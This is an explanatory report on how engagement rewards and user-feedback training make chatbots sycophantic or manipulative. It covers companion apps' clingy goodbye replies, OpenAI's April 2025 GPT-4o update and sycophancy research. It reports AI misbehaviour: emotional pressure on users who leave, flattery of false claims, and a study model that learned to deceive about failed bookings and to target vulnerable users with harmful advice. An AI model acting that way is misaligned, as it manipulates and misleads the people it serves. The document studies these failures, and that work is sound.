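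Meta's main reward signal came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these only to help select example replies for fine-tuning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night, so training directly on that signal risked teaching it to flatter. The team became more cautious after one version scored very well on its reward model while use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta therefore had a commercial reason for its restraint, since optimising too hard for the reward model's score had stopped increasing engagement.

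Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies train in the same way. But a reward for continued conversation could plausibly favour intimacy without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Couples in love talk a lot anyway, so the romance may not have caused the extra messages. However, predicting whether a conversation will continue doesn't require knowing the cause, so a reward model trained only to do that could still give romantic replies a higher score.

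### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before closing the app, so the chatbot can reply before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps replied. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and classed one as manipulative if it used emotional pressure or ignored the goodbye.

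| App | Manipulative replies | Advertisements at the time | Paid extras at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, hinted that the user would miss something, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

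De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. After the other tactics, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, but enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants said again that they were leaving.

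An extra minute does little harm, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a companion does this every night. But it does show that use can rise without people enjoying themselves more, contrary to what Chai's researchers assumed.

De Freitas and colleagues then asked another 1,137 people to imagine receiving one of these replies and to rate, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after the hint of one more thing, 70 after a plea not to leave and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. A company that depends on subscriptions therefore has a reason to remove clingy replies, but little reason to remove the hint, which kept people in the conversation longest. Character.AI uses the same curiosity more conventionally in its drama series, by putting the last two episodes behind a paywall.

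### Revenue, training or persona

Advertising isn't necessary for manipulative goodbyes, since Replika carried no ads and produced them more than twice as often as Chai, which did carry ads. The two worst apps both sold advertising, but with only five commercial apps, that could easily be a coincidence. All five sold paid extras and Flourish did not, which fits the idea that wanting people's money leads to manipulation. Flourish is also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its revenue, purpose and persona all differ from those of the others, so its lack of manipulative goodbyes can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

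Training on engagement is not a simple explanation either. Chai, the only company in the group known to have trained its model to favour replies that kept people talking, had the lowest rate of the commercial apps. It may have changed its reward since 2023, or its reward model may have learned to score clingy replies lower because annoyed users asked for different ones. The researchers also accessed Chai and Flourish through automated connections and most of the others through ordinary accounts, which might have affected the comparison.

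The characters' personas probably explain much of the manipulation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters that appeared on the screen. A character described as a possessive boyfriend will behave like one, and some users want that. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Most resisted the manipulation they noticed, but a few preferred it because they found it comforting or entertaining. The companies still bear some responsibility, because they decide which characters to display. If they promote the characters people use most, this can favour manipulative personas even when engagement plays no part in training the model.

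De Freitas and colleagues do not establish why companion chatbots respond to users' goodbyes as they do. An app maker could narrow down the cause by testing the same model with several character descriptions, and the same description with models trained on different rewards, then comparing the responses.

### A month with a more or less friendly model

Whatever makes a companion seek a relationship, the more important question is what that does to people over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this behaviour directly. They worked with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a vector that captured the difference between relationship-seeking replies and impersonal ones. Relationship-seeking replies showed emotion and humour, claimed lived experience and expressed interest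 in the user. If h is the model's internal state as it writes and v is the vector, the researchers changed the state to

h + λv.

The model behaved normally at λ = 0, was extremely warm at λ = 1, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Unlike a written instruction, the setting was hard for users to override.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, representative of the population, to one of five settings. Participants talked to the model about either politics or personal and emotional matters for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

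At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the impersonal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the impersonal ones. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. A moderate relationship-seeking setting, around λ = 0.5, was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the highest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about λ = 0.28, already in the range where attachment grows.

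Attachment persisted as enjoyment faded. People who used a relationship-seeking model reported six points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They were also nearly six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though their sense that the AI understood them declined.

The researchers describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Chance fluctuations in ratings would put some people in that group, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentage. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of an impersonal one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional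 matters, it was one more in every 11. The experiment measured intentions and feelings in people who had agreed to a fixed schedule, so it could not show whether they would have used the AI more if left alone.

None of this improved their health. After a month, emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) was the same with warm and cold models, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the researchers suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm.

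These results weaken the argument that subscriptions align a company's interests with those of its customers. Retention is a better guide to satisfaction than minutes of use if people cancel what they no longer enjoy. But someone who enjoys a companion less each week and dreads losing it may keep paying, and would appear in the company's retention figures as a success. A week-long test like Meta's has a different weakness, because it measures people's responses while the novelty is strongest.

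### The evidence on loneliness

In earlier work, however, De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of their experiments, people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. Kirk and colleagues also cite studies that report less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among users.

These findings can be compatible with the month-long trial. Kirk and colleagues compared warm AI with cold AI, so their comparison would not detect any comfort that people get from talking to either. They also measured health at the end of a month, and a benefit that people feel during or soon after a conversation may not last that long. In their data, mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better with relationship-seeking models, but this advantage shrank over the weeks.

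A representative sample also includes many people with friends and family to talk to, and ten minutes with a chatbot may do little for them. Someone who is isolated could gain much more, but could also be more at risk of depending on it. Current evidence suggests that companions can relieve loneliness for a while, but that making them more affectionate has no lasting benefit for the average person, which makes it hard to justify charging extra for romance.

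### Lawsuits and laws

In the best-known lawsuit, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. According to her complaint, he had been paying for the monthly subscription. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. Garcia's legal theory did not depend on whether the company made its money from subscribers or advertisers.

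California's companion chatbot law, in force since the start of 2026, also does not address revenue. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators dropped that requirement, so a company can comply without changing what it trains its chatbot to maximise. The EU's proposed KIDS Act could go further for minors.

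Regulators and app stores have mostly acted on data, age checks and sexual content. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner about €5 million in April 2025 over data handling and age verification, according to NeuronFeed's *What Replika Is*. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide after journalists found that the app's characters had sent children sexual messages. Talkie was once the largest source of revenue for its Chinese owner, MiniMax, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

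*Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that journalists obtained company documents showing that Talkie was designed to deepen users' emotional bonds. Users spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Apple gave sexual content as its only reason for removing Talkie.

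## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the plan had potential. At the time, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, carried no advertisements and earned most of its revenue from subscriptions.

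OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is brief and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training and testing in more detail.

### The added reward signal

OpenAI usually develops and tests many small changes separately, then combines the successful ones into a single updated model. After supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model with several reward signals for such things as correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether the answer follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

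The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

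A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are

candid: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w, the weight on what users like, exceeds one-third. If w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone. Both changes together raise w to 0.4, so training starts to favour flattery.

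In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so the April update may have changed how OpenAI used the data rather than introduced it.

ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal. The earlier one included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI's accounts don't list this instruction among the causes.

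### What the tests found

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | No reason found to stop the release |
| Expert testers | Extended conversations with the model, informally called "vibe checks" | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
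| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the checks required before release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter people and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

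The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The engineers had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to help judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. Serious effects on a few people can also be lost in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to change an average rating noticeably even if all of them got worse.

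OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good results everywhere else. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

### The withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that the company had finished the rollback for free users and hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

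OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the April update properly because it expected people to notice little difference.

### Return visits and the decision to release

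Seven months later, a New York Times investigation described return visits as a larger factor in the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected because they judged their work by how impressive the technology was rather than by how many people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

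The account of the decision comes from anonymous staff. Four employees said users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

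Much of this matches OpenAI's own account, which also says that some testers were uneasy but the company went with the encouraging A/B results. But OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right about the Slack channel, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but never recorded it as a test result.

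According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier version from late March, and kept its improvements in maths, science and coding. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Withdrawing HH therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that OpenAI considered too agreeable.

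The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Many of them had used the chatbot for weeks or months, but the April update was available for only about five days. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his suicide, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against GPT-4o as a whole than against the April update, and they can't show how many crises would have happened without the chatbot.

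OpenAI was open about its interest in return visits. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the aim as "healthy engagement" and said the company watches whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. OpenAI had reason to be careful with that inference. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that began in autumn 2024, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but even then, frequent use is weak evidence that a product is helping.

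Some employees had raised similar concerns years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, studied the company's technology in 2020, when Replika was using it for companion chatbots. She told the newspaper that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was recalling debates about Replika, so her comment is evidence that OpenAI knew of the general risk, not that anyone warned it about HH.

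### A longer reliance on user preferences

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), traced the problem further back than the April thumbs signal. According to passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Unlike hired raters, these users had no instructions to favour accuracy over flattery.

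People involved in the training told the Journal that early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily in this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This would explain why GG was already too agreeable before the April update. The evidence again comes from insiders' memories, and OpenAI has not published how much of GPT-4o's training used such comparisons.

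Legal investigations could produce better evidence. Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026, asking about sycophancy and its methods for maintaining engagement. In October, at least eight states sued the company under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa's complaint alleges that the chatbot seems agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Like the A/B results, that average gives little information about the heaviest users.

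### OpenAI's statement of what it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, begins from the principle that "our goal isn't to hold your attention". The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It repeated the promise about time spent in its later advertising principles. But in the August statement, OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people ChatGPT helps will "subscribe for the long haul".

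These aims rule out rewarding a model for dragging out a conversation, as Chai did in its simplest reward for companion chatbots, but they don't rule out HH, which did well on daily returns in its A/B test. A person may come back every morning because ChatGPT solved a problem the day before or because it praised a bad business plan. OpenAI can't distinguish the two by counting visits; it would have to measure whether people achieved what they wanted. In the statement, OpenAI promises better measures of long-term usefulness but gives no results from them.

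OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, said it had changed its use of feedback, and planned to have ChatGPT help people think through major personal decisions instead of deciding for them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

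### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users disliked GPT-5, the safer model. They described it as cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had also removed the menu for choosing between models (Evans, 2025), so people who preferred GPT-4o could not keep using it. The company later brought GPT-4o back as an option.

By October, Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, and customers could choose among several personalities. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it wanted people to get back to their lives. The two aims can be compatible, because people can visit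 daily without staying long, but the daily-user goal gave staff a reason to see GPT-5's lack of warmth as a commercial problem.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but that assumption is probably too low, since the New York Times had reported hundreds of millions. Protesters complained that the newest model, GPT-5.2, had extra safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One compared how different models say "I love you" and wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it."

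Public complaints tend to come from people with strong feelings, and those attached to GPT-4o may have valued its humour or familiar style rather than its flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) provides better evidence of a demand for affirmation. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments collected from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Many users found the praise irritating or distrusted it, and one who had tested weak business ideas on the chatbot called it a "yes man". But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support. The researchers estimated how common each theme was by counting keywords, so the study is better evidence that both groups exist than of how large they are.

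### Commercial pressure, a training error or what users wanted

Commercial pressure best explains the decision to release HH. As at Netflix, frequent use was a sign that people would keep paying, so it was valuable to have more users returning each day. OpenAI also depended on investors, and a company that raises money by showing growth will want more daily users however it charges them. People comparing subscriptions with advertising can easily overlook that incentive.

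Commercial pressure does less to explain why this update was so much more flattering than earlier ones. It also didn't require OpenAI to release models without a test for sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival that also sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Claude, had developed one in 2022. Commercial pressure explains the withdrawal only if OpenAI feared for its reputation more than it valued the extra visits. That is quite possible, but it is not a strong explanation, because it would have fitted equally well if OpenAI had kept HH.

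A mistake in combining the reward signals would explain why the change was sudden and why each ingredient did well when tested separately. It also fits OpenAI's failure to prepare anyone for a noticeable change in personality. It doesn't explain why GG was too agreeable before the April signal existed, or why OpenAI overruled the testers. OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs data by retraining HH without it, and the effect of the system prompt by running the original HH with the old and new versions. It has published neither comparison, so its explanation remains an informed judgement about a model in which several things changed at once.

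Users' preferences explain why the thumbs data and head-to-head comparisons favoured agreement, why HH won its A/B test, and why OpenAI lost some goodwill when it made ChatGPT less validating. They don't explain the uproar in April, unless the people who complained were unlike those in the test or came to dislike the flattery once they noticed it. Both are plausible. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and someone who enjoys a compliment once can be annoyed by it the tenth time.

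Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this pressure extends beyond OpenAI, because companies can easily collect signs of immediate approval, while regret and progress towards a person's goals appear much later. They also blame retention targets and charging by use, which both reward continued interaction. They propose that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, which would act as a coach and disagree with the user when it matters. This would suit people who know they want candour, but someone who turns to ChatGPT for reassurance about a delusion would probably leave the mode off.

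## Which training signals make a model flatter or manipulate

Researchers outside OpenAI have changed the training signal in controlled experiments, mostly on models smaller than GPT-4o, and measured how often the model tells people what they want to hear.

### Raters who prefer agreement

The older explanation for sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them, so preference training teaches a model to agree. Much of the evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

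To find out whether raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Let φ be +1 when answer A shows more of a feature, −1 when answer B does and 0 when they are equal. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then

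1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)),

where each α measures how much one feature counts. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 partly on people's choices between replies. Sharma and colleagues tested it on replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the endorsement, but lost 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what would happen with ordinary replies. The same reward model chose less sycophantic replies when the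 conversations included a request for truthful answers.

Training Claude 2 with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that earlier training stages also contributed to the sycophancy.

Agreeing with a user is also often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by grading whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to record diverse values in five countries.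 Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

The datasets differed most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups saw different questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that a company can influence how much flattery its raters reward.

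### Training on users' approval

Hired raters usually have no personal stake in an answer, and the model knows nothing about them. But users often describe themselves and their problems, so a model trained on their feedback could learn which users it can please with bad advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this possibility with simulated users.

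The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that were rated well and less likely to give the kinds that were rated badly. The new version talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

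| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Travel booking | No mention of an error that had blocked the booking | Claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The pleasant experience of having tried it | Leave out the drawbacks |
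| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, but every user in these runs rewarded them. That is implausible for therapy, so Williams and colleagues cut the share of users who did so to 2 per cent. The model still learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

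If 2 per cent of users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 per cent of them. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of pleases everyone. Training on user approval therefore favours the second model, as long as the conversations contain some clue about which group a user belongs to and the small group appears often enough for the model to learn from.

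Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A reviewer who read 100 random therapy conversations would expect to find only about two harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in therapy, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though still poorly. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained and went on to produce more harmful ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had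 succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather. The filter often missed this.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained it to write such reasoning. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent. But the result suggests that asking a model to think about the user's welfare wouldn't fix the problem.

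No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from users' approval, but not how often this happens in a commercial product. The danger in practice depends on whether some real users approve of answers that harm them, as some of the people who sought affirmation from ChatGPT about trauma or isolation probably would.

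### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) challenged the older account by measuring sycophancy after every major stage of training. Few developers release the intermediate versions of a model, so the researchers used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose intermediate versions were available.

The model took three tests. In the first, it answered maths and medical questions and then faced increasingly forceful objections. The score is how often it abandoned a correct answer. In the second, a user described their background and opinions, then asked which of two positions the model supported. In the third, known as ELEPHANT, the model gave personal advice, and a second model judged whether each reply validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. All scores below are percentages.

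| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
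| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, including those where the score fell, the average change was a rise of about 0.3 points.

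The stage at which sycophancy appeared varied by test. Supervised fine-tuning raised sycophancy on personal advice by 27 to 35 points, but models gave up correct answers most readily straight after pre-training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, is hard to attribute to human approval because it came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

The 92 per cent figure slightly understates the importance of later training. A model that ignored the user's opinions would score about 50 on the second test, so the excess over 50 is a better measure of sycophancy. Tülu 3's excess after supervised fine-tuning was 83 per cent of its excess after preference training, and OLMo 3's was 68 per cent of its final excess.

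Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded each final model's internal state as it read an answer that agreed with the user, a₊, and one that disagreed, a₋. The average difference gives a direction,

v = average of (a₊ − a₋).

Adding the direction v to the state of SmolLM3 or Tülu 3 made the model's replies clearly more sycophantic, but had little effect on OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how far each training example moved the model's state along v.

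Examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training had similar average scores, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also for supervised fine-tuning, and datasets built around personas tended to score highly. But high-scoring examples often contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly detect cheerfulness. The number of examples is also a crude guide to their influence. In all three preference datasets, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, as the older account would predict, but training on these datasets didn't change the models' behaviour much.

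These results are good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general. They are much weaker evidence about companies that train on live user behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because all three models learned from fixed datasets. Their developers also trained them directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model to score new ones, so the models had less opportunity to discover new kinds of flattery. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. Human raters may therefore have influenced the examples indirectly.

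### Telling tact from deference

Some of the rise on the advice test may reflect greater politeness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied Reddit posts where the top-ranked comment said the poster had behaved badly. They had a language model rewrite those comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while keeping the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98 per cent of cases, yet they scored as much more sycophantic on ELEPHANT's measures and on a similar measure of positive tone. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer people considerately, so it could raise an ELEPHANT score without making the model any less willing to disagree.

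Li, Menon and colleagues largely avoided this problem in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) by comparing each model's verdicts with one another. They showed seven models the same 200 Reddit posts twice, once as a story about somebody else and once as the user's own message. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user between 28 per cent (Claude) and 46 per cent (Llama) of the time. The models rarely changed their verdict in the other direction. Only the first version came with an instruction to evaluate the behaviour, which may explain some of the withheld judgements, but polite wording alone could not affect the result.

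Most of the models withheld more criticism when told about the user's feelings, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. The increase for Google's Gemini was 17 to 25 percentage points. People who most need an honest second opinion may therefore be less likely to get one.

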